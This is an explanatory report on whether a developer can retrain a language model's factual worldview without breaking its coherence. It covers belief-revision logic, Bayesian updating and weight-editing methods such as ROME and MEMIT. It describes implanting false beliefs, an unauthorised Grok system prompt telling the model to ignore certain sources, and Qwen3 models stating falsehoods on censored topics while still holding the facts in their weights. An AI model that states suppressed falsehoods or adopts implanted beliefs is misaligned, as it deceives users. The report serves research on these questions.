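# Can a developer retrain a language model's worldview without breaking its coherence?

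## What a language model's beliefs are and how training changes them

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece, after training on a very large body of human writing. People ask such models about climate, economics, history and elections, and the companies that build them do not always like the answers. Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* reports that in June 2025 Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, promised that a coming version of Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and that xAI would then retrain on the result. Retraining of this kind would succeed if the model's new beliefs fit together and its other abilities survived. Whether a developer can achieve that depends on what a model's beliefs are and which part of its training produced them.

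### How training puts facts into a model

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the example prompt "New Orleans is in". The model turns each token into a list of numbers, then updates these lists through a long series of computations called layers. Within each layer, an operation called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the list for "Orleans" gains information about "New". A small neural network then transforms each list separately. The last layer yields a probability for every possible next token. Here, a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. To produce a whole answer, the software repeatedly picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

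The weights are the numbers that fix what each layer computes. A model has billions of them, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes from each input using those weights. A fact that the model can recall in any conversation must therefore be stored in the weights. If a fact appears only in a user's message, it affects only the activations.

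Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, sets the weights. The model receives the opening of a passage and predicts what comes next, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly so that the token which really came next would have had a higher probability. Over a passage of tokens x₁, x₂, … the quantity to be made small is

loss = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

The formula has no term for truth. It favours "Paris" after "the capital of France is" because that statement appears often in the corpus, and it would favour a widely repeated falsehood for the same reason. Models need not be indifferent to truth, however. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a system can track the truth as a means to some other goal. Evolution, for example, selected humans for reproductive success, and humans still get many things right.

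Midtraining and post-training follow pretraining. Midtraining has no standard meaning, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between the other two that uses more specialised data than pretraining and more data than post-training. Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. The open model family described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is a useful example because its developers published the data and saved weights of every stage. Pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining then used 100 billion tokens of text chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering. Post-training consisted of training on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass some check.

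For the version with 32 billion weights, everything before post-training took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors, including a day and a half of midtraining. Post-training took about nine days. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the whole run cost $2.75 million at a rental price of two dollars per processor-hour, excluding substantial research and changes to the recipe. A developer who repeats pretraining to change what a model learned from it would be repeating the most expensive part of the run.

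Grok goes through the same stages. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) lists pretraining, "targeted midtraining" and post-training. According to xAI's *Public summary of training content for Grok 4.5 update for Grok 4.6*, the training text contained more than 10 trillion tokens, and xAI made Grok 4.6 by further post-training and finetuning the saved weights of Grok 4.5. A new version therefore does not necessarily involve a new corpus.

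Finetuning is the general name for further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. It can adjust every weight, but many developers use a cheaper technique, low-rank adaptation, which Hu and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W as it is and learns an addition to it:

W′ = W + γBA.

Here γ is a constant, and B and A are long, thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a "rank" of 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so together they hold about 131,000 numbers, less than one per cent as many. The pair forms an adapter, which a developer can load or remove without changing W. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that adapters learn as well as full finetuning on datasets of typical post-training size, but do worse once the data exceed the adapter's capacity. An adapter can therefore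 learn a limited revision, but it is poorly suited to learning a rewritten corpus.

A system prompt is text that the developer places before the user's conversation to give the model instructions or information. It involves no training and affects the model only through its activations, so the model is unchanged once the text is removed.

### What counts as a belief

To judge a revision, this report treats a claim as a model's belief if the model consistently answers, reasons and acts as if the claim were true. A worldview is a large set of connected factual beliefs, together with the trust in sources that supports them. Neither definition implies anything about consciousness, and philosophers still dispute whether models have beliefs in any fuller sense. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) uses much the same definition of belief, counting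 a model as believing a fact if it behaves as if it does.

"Reasons and acts" is the hardest part to satisfy. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a narrower behavioural test, taken from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, which checks whether a model consistently outputs a claim, or text consistent with it, when asked about it directly. This test is workable for ordinary knowledge but too easy to pass after a deliberate revision, because a developer can train the model to give the direct answer and change nothing else.

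Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turn the wider idea into a statistical test. In one of their settings a model reads a patient's record and answers sixteen different prompts about it: how probable chronic kidney disease is, whether the patient should have a test, whether to take a bet at given odds. Smolin and Wilder then look for a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, that predicts all of the answers. They interpret z as the model's credence, or degree of belief, that the patient has the disease. For a yes-or-no decision j they assume that

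logit Pr(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z),

where logit(p) is log(p/(1 − p)), αⱼ is the general pull of that prompt towards "yes", and βⱼ is the strength with which the credence drives the decision. If no value of z does the job, the sixteen answers have no common source and talk of belief explains nothing. For the most capable models one number did predict the answers well, at least in decisions of this restricted kind, and that is a fair reason to use the word.

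Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to look inside the model for an internal mark that it uses to separate true sentences from false ones and to choose its output. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that takes only the model's activations as input and learns to sort them. An internal mark would be especially useful where behaviour is ambiguous, such as when a developer has trained a model to keep quiet.

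None of these definitions requires a belief to be true, so a developer may succeed completely in getting a model to believe a false claim. Truth is still the standard of correctness for beliefs, and a false belief is defective, as *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues.

### What a model says, what it suppresses and what it believes

Suppose a developer wants a model to believe that cakes bake at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F. This example comes from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) and has the advantage of being politically neutral.

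The quickest way to get a model to state a claim, such as that cakes bake at 450°F, is to put it in the system prompt. When asked for the right temperature, the model may reply, "According to the information provided, cakes bake at 450°F." The model is following an instruction and cites the prompt as its source, and without the prompt it goes back to 350°F. Sutradhar and Roger score this kind of answer as a failure because they want the model to assert the claim as its own knowledge. A model that leaves out "according to the information provided" may still only be following an instruction, but this is harder to recognise.

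Suppression changes what a model will state, and developers can cause it in post-training by rewarding approved answers. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies suppression in Qwen3, a family of Chinese models whose training makes them refuse, deflect or state falsehoods on politically sensitive subjects. When asked how policies in Xinjiang have affected Uyghur cultural traditions, one of these models answered that the Chinese government has always protected and promoted them. The researchers then wrote the start of a user's objection, beginning with "No", and had the model continue it. The continuation mentioned alleged restrictions on the Uyghur language in schools and its replacement by Mandarin, so the information was still in the weights. The model may only have been imitating what an objecting user would write,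 and a single continuation cannot rule that out. The case for suppression is stronger because Qwen3 also sometimes answers ordinary questions on these subjects correctly.

One sign that a model believes a claim is that it relies on the claim when answering questions about other subjects. Slocum and colleagues ask their models for the code of a smart oven, the safety rules of a commercial bakery, and a rough estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. A model that believed the false claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F might answer the budget question by saying, "Ovens that run at 450°F all day wear out quickly, so allow for early replacement." The model would be using the claim as a premise, as it uses ordinary knowledge, even though nobody had mentioned cakes or asked about temperature.

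In all three cases, the model may answer "450°F" when asked "At what temperature do cakes bake?", so someone who asks only that question may not be able to tell the cases apart. This matters a lot for contested subjects, because journalists, customers and regulators are most likely to ask the direct question.

### Four senses of coherence

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model's factual commitments are connected, so changing one can alter others. Keeping a model "coherent" through a revision can therefore mean several things, and a revised model may be coherent in one sense but not in another.

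The strictest kind of coherence is logical consistency. A consistent model does not assert both a claim and its negation, and if it accepts A and accepts that A implies B, it accepts B. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* uses questions of this form and discards cases where the model does not hold both premises, because those cases don't test the inference. For credences, the probabilities of A and not-A must add up to 1, and if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. A thoroughly false set of beliefs can satisfy all of these rules, so consistency is not evidence of accuracy.

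A second sense of coherence is agreement between a fact and its consequences, most of which follow through causes and evidence rather than logic alone. Slocum and colleagues ask whether the year would have a different length if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, or whether some other mechanism would preserve it. The claim about gravity doesn't settle this, so whoever writes the revision has to. Political claims leave more such questions open. A model that comes to hold that an honest election was fraudulent also needs some account of the recounts, the court cases and the officials who certified the result. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) makes this kind of agreement a condition of robust belief, and counts a correct answer as memorisation if the model's answers to neighbouring questions don't agree with one another.

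Coherence can also mean giving the same answer across contexts, such as in conversation and in code, or whether a question is friendly or hostile. One of Slocum and colleagues' models used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems but called the law false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Suppression tends to make a model incoherent in this sense too, as the Qwen3 example suggests.

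The last sense is that the model keeps its general abilities. The same weights serve many purposes, so training that installs a new account of the economy might also make the model worse at arithmetic or at telling real places from invented ones. Sutradhar and Roger check for both kinds of damage, using standard exams in mathematics, science and general knowledge and a separate test in which the model classifies names as real or fictional.

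### Four levers

A developer who wants to change a model's factual beliefs has four main levers.

- A prompt supplies the new claim, or a rule about which sources to trust, at the start of each conversation: in February 2025 an xAI employee told Grok in this way to ignore sources that described Musk or Donald Trump as spreaders of misinformation, a change that xAI called unauthorised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge*.
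- A direct weight edit computes a small change to chosen weights, so that a particular subject leads to a new answer, such as 450°F in place of 350°F.
- Document finetuning continues the training of a finished model on many machine-written articles, textbook passages and reports that all treat the new claim as true.
- A change of corpus adds, removes or rewrites documents in pretraining or midtraining, so that the model learns the new account along with everything else.

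Musk's announcement described the last of these. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher who worked at Twitter until Musk dismissed her in 2022, told Axios that altering the training data would be "fairly expensive", though she would not be surprised if his company tried.

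## Working out what the revised beliefs should be

Before using any of these methods, a developer has to decide what the model should believe afterward. A model that comes to accept that the Earth has not warmed since 1950 also has beliefs about thermometers, weather stations and the people who run them. Many of those beliefs support the claim the developer wants to remove, that the Earth has warmed. Since the 1970s, logicians and philosophers have studied how such a set of beliefs should change, and their theories give the clearest account of what a coherent revision would be.

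### Adding and removing beliefs

Most of this work builds on AGM theory, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) sets it out in full. The theory represents an agent's beliefs as a belief set K, a set of sentences that contains everything that follows logically from it. Logicians write Cn(K) for the consequences of K, so K = Cn(K). No person or model works out all the consequences of its beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi read K as the claims an agent is committed to, whether or not it has noticed them.

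A belief set can change in three ways:

- Expansion adds a claim p, with whatever follows from it, and removes nothing: K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other beliefs that p no longer follows from the rest.
- Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and removes any beliefs that would make the result inconsistent.

The Levi identity defines revision through the other two operations:

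K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p,

where ¬p means "not p". To accept that the Earth has not warmed, an agent first gives up the belief that it has, then adds the denial.

Giving up the old belief is the hard part, because other beliefs can imply it. Suppose K contains three claims: the temperature records show warming, the records are reliable, and if reliable records show warming then the Earth has warmed. Together they imply that the Earth has warmed. Deleting only that conclusion achieves nothing, because the three claims still imply it. The agent has to drop at least one of them, whereas a developer who merely suppresses the conclusion leaves all three in place.

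Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson gave six basic postulates for revision:

| Postulate | In symbols | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | The new set contains everything that follows from it. |
| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | The agent accepts the new claim. |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | Nothing enters except the new claim and what follows from it together with the old beliefs. |
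| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | If the new claim contradicts nothing, the agent adds it and gives up nothing. |
| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K ∗ p | The agent does not end up contradicting itself. |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K ∗ p = K ∗ q | Rewording the claim makes no difference. |

Success is the most controversial of the six, since an agent might reasonably find some claims too implausible to accept. Makinson later proposed "screened" revision, in which an agent rejects any input that conflicts with a protected core of beliefs. But a developer retrains a model to make it accept new beliefs, so the developer needs Success to hold.

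The postulates are also weak. An agent would satisfy them even if it responded to every contradiction by forgetting everything except the new claim and its consequences. A model revised in that way would believe only that the Earth has not warmed and what follows from that. Later logicians added conditions that protect beliefs unrelated to the new claim, and a developer needs such a condition too.

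Logicians also distinguish revision from updating, which is appropriate when the world has changed. If a country elects a new president, the old belief about who was president was true at the time, and the evidence for it remains valid. An ideological revision usually changes what the model believes was true all along, so all the evidence for the old belief needs a new explanation.

### Which beliefs give way

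In the warming case, an agent could keep its beliefs consistent by doubting that the records show warming, that they are reliable, or that reliable records settle the matter. The basic postulates allow any of these. To choose between them, Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by epistemic entrenchment, roughly how useful each belief is in inquiry and deliberation. An agent gives up its least entrenched beliefs first. A law of nature explains much more than a single observation, so the agent should normally keep the law.

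In symbols, p < q means that q is more entrenched than p, and a belief q survives the removal of p if

p < (p ∨ q),

where p ∨ q means "p or q". Let p be "the Earth has warmed" and q be "Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*". The claim that at least one of them is true would still have good support if the evidence for warming collapsed. It is therefore more entrenched than the claim about warming alone, and the belief about Shakespeare survives.

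In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024), Hase, Hofweber and colleagues connect this problem to the "web of belief" that the philosophers W. V. Quine and J. S. Ullian described in 1970. Beliefs at the core of the web are harder to overturn than those at its edge, although any belief can be overturned. A belief about the right temperature for baking a cake is near the edge, while the belief that the Earth is warming is closer to the core because beliefs about ice, crops, instruments and the competence of scientists connect to it.

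AGM theory takes the entrenchment ranking as given, but on contested subjects people disagree largely about the ranking itself. When someone disputes a temperature record, for example, some people would sooner doubt the thermometers than the person disputing them, and others the reverse. A developer who specifies only the new claim hasn't decided which existing beliefs the model should give up to accommodate it.

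A model's answers may not reveal its ranking either. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently, while Bob believes Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When both learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to. Beforehand, they would have given the same answers about the party and Smith, so a developer who asked only those questions could not have predicted the difference.

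Where a belief came from also matters. Suppose someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a historical novel and stops believing that she had any children. A reliable source later confirms that she had a child. The reader should now believe that, but has no reason to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter. Yet AGM's rules for contraction include a postulate called Recovery, K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p, under which removing a belief and then adding it back restores every belief that was removed with it. Recovery gives the wrong answer here because the reader no longer trusts the book those beliefs came from. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of the field, lists the lack of any record of where a belief came from among the main criticisms of the theory.

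### Revising more than once

A new worldview involves many changed claims, and the basic postulates cover only one change at a time. They do not constrain how an agent's entrenchment ranking should look after the change, although the next revision depends on it. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four further postulates in 1997 to fill the gap. According to one of them, a later claim that contradicts an earlier one cancels its effect:

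if q implies ¬p, then (K ∗ p) ∗ q = K ∗ q.

A developer who installs "no warming" and later regrets it would hope that reinstalling "warming" returns the model exactly to where it began, with its trust in the temperature records restored. The Cleopatra case gives a reason to doubt that this is always rational, because an agent that has come to distrust a source should not trust it fully again just because one of its claims turns out to be true. Logicians still disagree about how the ranking should shift after each revision. The question bears directly on trained systems, and *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) treats learning itself as repeated revision of this kind.

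### Revising degrees of belief

In AGM theory, an agent either believes a claim or does not. The main alternative, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains at length, uses credences (degrees of belief) and has two central rules.

The first rule is that credences should obey the laws of probability. One argument for it uses bets. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation should be willing to pay $75 for a bet that wins $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a bet that wins $100 if it is false. Exactly one of the bets will pay out, so buying both for $105 guarantees a loss of $5.

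The other rule, conditionalisation, governs change. On learning E, an agent moves its credence in any claim X from Cr(X) to

Cr′(X) = Cr(X and E) / Cr(E).

In other words, the agent rules out every possibility in which E is false and multiplies the probabilities of the rest by the same factor so that they add up to 1. This keeps their ratios the same, so a remaining possibility that was twice as probable as another is still twice as probable.

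Conditionalisation makes the agent certain of E, so its credence in E being false falls to zero. Scaling cannot raise a credence of zero, so a model that became certain that the Earth has not warmed could never learn otherwise by this rule. Richard Jeffrey's version lets the credence in E rise to any chosen value, such as 95%, and scales the possibilities where E is true and those where it is false to fit. A developer who might want to correct the revision later has good reason to avoid making the model certain of E.

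### A worked example: denying that the Earth has warmed

The following numbers are invented, but they show what happens when an agent denies something for which it has good evidence. Suppose a model starts with equal credence that the Earth has and has not warmed since 1950. Five record-keepers then all report warming. If the Earth has warmed, they were certain to report it. If it has not, there are only two ways in which all five could have gone wrong:

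- All the record-keepers share a fault, such as a flawed method of adjusting old readings, that makes them report warming whatever the truth. The prior probability of such a fault is 0.1%.
- There is no shared fault, and each record-keeper independently made an error with a probability of 1 in 10. The probability of five such errors is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

The probability of the records if there was no warming is therefore

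0.001 + 0.999 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.00101.

The records had a probability of 1 if the Earth warmed and 0.00101 if it didn't, so they favour warming by about 990 to 1. The model started out treating the two possibilities as equally likely, so its credence in warming should now be about 99.9%.

Its credence in the shared fault should be about 0.2%, double the prior of 0.1%, because the reports were certain to appear if there was a fault and had about an even chance of appearing if there wasn't.

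Now suppose that a developer makes the model accept that there was no warming, while it still knows what the records show. Only the two kinds of error are left to explain them. The credence in the shared fault becomes

0.001 / 0.00101 ≈ 0.99,

so it must rise from about 0.2% to about 99%. The remaining 1% goes to five separate errors. Coincidence is a poor explanation here because it was already about a hundred times less probable than a common fault. Adding more independent record-keepers would make it poorer still. A coherent model that denies a well-attested fact will therefore tend to believe in something that misled all the witnesses at once.

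A developer may only want the model to be neutral about warming, but this has a similar effect on its other beliefs. By Jeffrey's rule, lowering the credence in warming from 99.9% to 50% raises the credence in the shared fault to about 50%. Under these assumptions, a model that is undecided about warming but still confident in the record-keepers is incoherent.

The loss of trust then spreads to subjects the developer did not set out to change. Suppose that the same five record-keepers report that a region has become wetter, that this claim also started at 50%, and that the shared fault would corrupt rainfall records as well. The original model should raise its credence in the claim to about 99.8%. A model that has accepted "no warming" should stay at about 50%, because its revised beliefs imply that the record-keepers would probably have reported this whether or not it was true.

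The developer could limit how far the model's distrust spreads by specifying a narrower fault, such as one that affects only thermometers. The model could then still trust the same people about rain. But a narrower fault is never more probable than the broader category it belongs to, and the developer needs to give the model a reason to believe in that particular fault. If the developer doesn't specify the fault, the model has to work out for itself how far to extend its distrust.

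People's beliefs about the climate seem to have a similar structure. *Rational Irrationality* (2016) fitted a Bayesian network, a model of how credences depend on one another, to data on these beliefs. Among a small number of American conservatives who actively distrusted climate scientists, information about the scientific consensus moved belief away from it. This can be consistent with Bayes' rule because they trusted the source so little. A revised language model with similar distrust might become more confident in its new belief when a user quotes the evidence against it.

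This calculation describes a coherent end state, but ordinary training does not ensure that a model reaches it. According to *Are language models rational?*, finetuning and editing change a model from outside, so they are not the model's rational response to evidence. The paper argues that the resulting beliefs should still cohere, however the model acquired them.

### Defining the right result

The warming example has a definite answer because it supplies every probability, which real revisions do not. Hase and colleagues list twelve open problems with knowledge editing, which they call model editing, in three groups: defining the task, building tests for it, and assuming that models have editable beliefs at all. Five concern how to define the task.

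The problem of background beliefs is that the right conclusion from new evidence depends on the model's existing beliefs. Hase and colleagues illustrate it with the raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", so a green apple, which is neither black nor a raven, seems to support the claim about ravens. How much support it gives depends on how many objects remain unseen. If every raven so far was black and the last unseen object turns out to be a green apple, the claim is proven. If countless objects remain unseen, the apple gives almost no support. Two agents with different beliefs about the number of objects can therefore rationally draw different conclusions from the same apple.

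Priors about sources work the same way. If the warming example had started with a 1% probability of a shared fault, the same records would have favoured warming by about 100 to 1 instead of 990 to 1. A surprising answer from a revised model may therefore result from faulty revision, or it may follow reasonably from a belief that nobody checked. Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier work on editing that accounted for a model's background beliefs, and they recommend measuring these beliefs by prompting or with probes.

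A new claim may fit many possible worlds even when the background beliefs are known. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the world most similar to the actual one, but it is often unclear which world that is. Simple negations cause the same problem. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, there is little reason to prefer any one of the many other possible homes. "The Earth has not warmed" leaves open whether temperatures fell or stayed level, and whether the scientists who reported warming were careless or dishonest. Developers who retrain models on synthetic documents deal with this by first writing a detailed description of the intended world, called a universe context.

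Some claims have consequences that nobody can list. Hase and colleagues call this the problem of complete corrigibility, the ability to make a model accept any belief. For example, if the Moon were made of cheese, it is unclear whether the Apollo astronauts brought cheese back and described it as rock. Revising core beliefs would be the hardest test of an editing method, but nobody can write the correct answers for such a test.

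A developer can do more about missing context. A typical edit consists of a prompt, "The Space Needle is in", and a new completion, "London". The edit leaves out who made the claim, what the evidence is, and whether someone moved the tower or it has always stood in London. People routinely use such information to decide what to believe. If an edit contradicts the model's evidence without explaining it, the model is in the same position as in the warming example, except that there is no fault to blame.

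Whether a model should accept a requested revision also depends on who requests it. A developer may want the model to accept any revision made in training but resist false claims from users in conversation. In research that Hase and colleagues cite, chatbots accepted some of the false claims that users pressed on them and rejected others. If a test does not specify who is asking, evaluators cannot tell whether a refusal is desirable or a failed edit.

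Their last problem of definition is how much computation to spend on coherence. Working out every consequence of a new belief could take unlimited computation, so a sensible agent stops at some point and turns to its other tasks. A developer needs to decide which consequences matter enough to check.

### Writing the tests

Three more problems concern benchmarks, the standard question sets researchers use to score a method. Many consequences of a belief are only probable, and people find it hard to say how probable. For example, experts may reasonably disagree about how likely a new species is to be venomous, given that it is a vertebrate. If they fall into two camps, the average of their answers may be a figure that neither camp accepts. Experts would probably have the same difficulty deciding how far "no warming" should lower a model's confidence in glacier measurements.

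Vague claims make this worse. Researchers have edited models using a dataset that labels "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck" as true. Whether it is true depends on who counts: only someone with $20 left after paying for essentials, or also someone with $1,000. Political claims are often this vague, so a developer should replace them with claims about a defined quantity, place and period before trying to install them. Otherwise a model could change its definition of "paycheck to paycheck" without changing its beliefs about people's finances.

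Hase and colleagues also point out that most editing tests replace a true answer with a false one, although developers usually say they want to fix errors. Earlier work found that inserting falsehoods is easier than correcting mistakes, so success on these tests is weak evidence that a method can correct a model's real errors.

### Whether a model has beliefs to revise

The remaining four problems concern whether a language model has beliefs that a theory of belief revision could apply to. The most serious doubt comes from pretraining. The text in a corpus has many authors who disagree, and a model predicts it best by inferring what sort of author is writing. Jacob Andreas proposed in 2022 that a language model simulates agents, and that "beliefs exist only for individual agents being modeled in context". If so, an edit might change what the model writes as a helpful assistant without changing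 what it writes as a climate scientist or a farmer. Hase and colleagues suggest that this could be why some edits work in one context and fail in another.

Other researchers have compared language models to databases. A database stores what people put into it and has no aim of its own to be true or consistent, so any contradiction in it is the fault of the people who maintain it. On this view, a developer cannot expect a model to work out the consequences of a new claim, and would have to enter each one separately.

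The main reply to both views is that post-training changes what a model is for. *Are language models rational?* agrees that a model fresh from pretraining probably has no beliefs, because its internal states only have to help predict text. In a common form of post-training, people rate the model's answers, and training strengthens whatever produced the higher-rated ones. If the raters reward truthful answers, training selects internal states partly because they contribute to truthfulness, so truth becomes part of their function. Since the real world contains no contradictions, states whose function is to represent it should not contradict one another. Post-training thus pushes a model towards one set of beliefs that aims at the truth, in place of the many sets held by the people who wrote its training text.

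The paper acknowledges that raters can reward only what they believe to be true, and that pretraining on inconsistent text continues to work against coherence. Ideological revision faces a further difficulty. If a developer rewards answers for fitting an outlook, whether or not they are true, the argument no longer shows that the model's internal states aim at truth, which weakens the case for expecting them to be coherent.

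How far training has pushed current models toward having beliefs is an empirical question. Smolin and Wilder's single-credence results are evidence that a model has one set of beliefs, at least when the model is capable and the decisions are restricted. Slocum and colleagues' model, trained to believe in an inverse-cube law of gravity, is evidence that an implanted belief can remain tied to a context. The sensible position is that post-trained models have beliefs on many ordinary subjects, and that a developer has to show, for each revision, that the new claim has become one of the model's beliefs.

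When a revision fails to spread to related beliefs, Hase and colleagues see three possible causes: the method was poor, the model cannot keep its beliefs consistent in general, or it is still imitating the people who wrote its training text. Asking the unrevised model the same kinds of questions would help distinguish these causes. If its answers about warming are consistent and the revised model's are not, the revision probably caused the inconsistency.

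A language model may have beliefs without having a way to revise them. Pretraining uses a fixed body of text, and raters judge answers by a fixed idea of what is true, so neither process directly teaches a model how to absorb a surprising fact. Hase and colleagues ask why a few training steps that make "Cowboy Carter" a more probable answer to a question about Beyoncé's latest album should amount to a rational change of mind about Beyoncé. When they compared an edited model with an ideal Bayesian agent, the edits did not spread properly to related facts. However, researchers have found that models sometimes learn more during finetuning from sources that have proved informative. If developers could use this tendency, a revision that came with credible sources might spread further than a bare assertion.

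The twelfth problem is that it is unclear where a model keeps its credences. It can express 80% confidence by giving the answer "Cowboy Carter" a probability of 80%, or by writing "I am 80% sure" with a probability close to 100%. An edit that changes one of these may leave the other as it was. *Are language models rational?* proposes a measure that uses only the probabilities of the model's replies. It asks "Is it the case that p?", adds up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing, and does the same for all the ways of disagreeing:

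credence in p = agree / (agree + disagree).

The formula leaves out evasive replies, such as a statement that an AI model cannot discuss the topic, so it can still give a credence for a model that usually declines to answer. But the measure works only if the model's replies reflect what it believes. It would fail for a model that had learned to lie, as the paper acknowledges, and suppression may produce such a model.

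## Editing single facts in the weights and checking their consequences

Direct weight editing is the most targeted of the four methods, because it changes a single claim without training the model on any new text. The editor supplies only the new claim, so the model has to infer the consequences itself. This makes editing a good test of whether a model can revise its beliefs coherently.

### Finding a fact in the weights

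Editing methods treat a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. For example, "The Space Needle is in Seattle" becomes (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). An edit replaces the object, such as changing Seattle to Paris. The editor first needs to know which weights to change.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, stores facts. They ran prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved all the activations. Then they ran each prompt again with random noise added to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. They repeated the noisy run while restoring one saved activation at a time. Restoring the activation in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name brought back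 8.7 of the 18.6 points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward network, a small neural network inside each layer, and little came from attention.

A feed-forward layer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, W. If k is the list of numbers that reaches W, and v is the list that comes out, then

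v = Wk.

Meng and colleagues interpret this as a lookup in a store of facts. The list k is a key that identifies the subject, such as the Space Needle. The list v is a value that encodes what the model associates with that subject, including its location. Later layers use v to predict the next token. To change the fact, an editor changes W so that the same key produces a different value.

### ROME: one new fact

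Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), has three steps:

- **Find the key.** The editor runs the model on "Space Needle" after various snippets of random text and averages the keys at the name's last token. Call the result kₑ.
- **Find the new value.** The editor searches for a value vₑ that makes "Paris" probable after "The Space Needle is in". A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "The Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the Space Needle remains a tower.
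- **Change the matrix.** The editor replaces W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ, where Λ = (vₑ − Wkₑ) / ((C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀkₑ).

Here Wkₑ is the value the model currently retrieves, so vₑ − Wkₑ is the change the edit must make. The matrix C equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys already in use, and the editor estimates C from a sample of Wikipedia text. The superscript ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row (or swaps the rows and columns of a matrix), and ⁻¹ denotes a matrix inverse. Multiplying Ŵ by kₑ gives Wkₑ + (vₑ − Wkₑ) = vₑ, so the edited layer returns exactly the new value. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ times the number (C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀk. The factor C⁻¹ keeps this number small for most keys in ordinary use, but the number can be large for a key that resembles kₑ.

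To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to insert into a model. They count an edit as effective if the model then gives the new answer a higher probability than the original one. On GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, 99.9% of ROME's edits were effective, and 99.1% were when they rephrased the question. The model still preferred the right answer for 78.9% of questions about similar subjects, compared with 83.0% before editing. Ordinary finetuning of a single layer was effective for every edit, but the model then preferred the right answer for only 10.3% of the questions about similar subjects.

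An edited model also elaborates on the new fact. After an edit that made Pierre Curie's field medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and was known for inventing the first vaccine. Its account of another physicist, Robert Millikan, did not change. The added details suggest that the edit does more than swap one word, but nobody chose them, and Meng and colleagues warn that their models invent plausible facts with no basis. On a political subject, a developer would have little control over what the model invented.

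### MEMIT and AlphaEdit: thousands of facts

A worldview contains far more than one claim, and ROME edits interfere with one another. On GPT-J, its scores held up for about 10 edits and had begun to fall by 32. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, therefore developed MEMIT, which inserts many facts at once. It looks for the change Δ that minimises

‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖².

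The columns of K₀ and V₀ are the keys and values of existing facts, those of K₁ and V₁ are the keys and values of the new ones, and ‖·‖² adds up the squares of all the entries. The first term penalises damage to old facts and the second penalises failure to store new ones. The solution is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = V₁ − WK₁.

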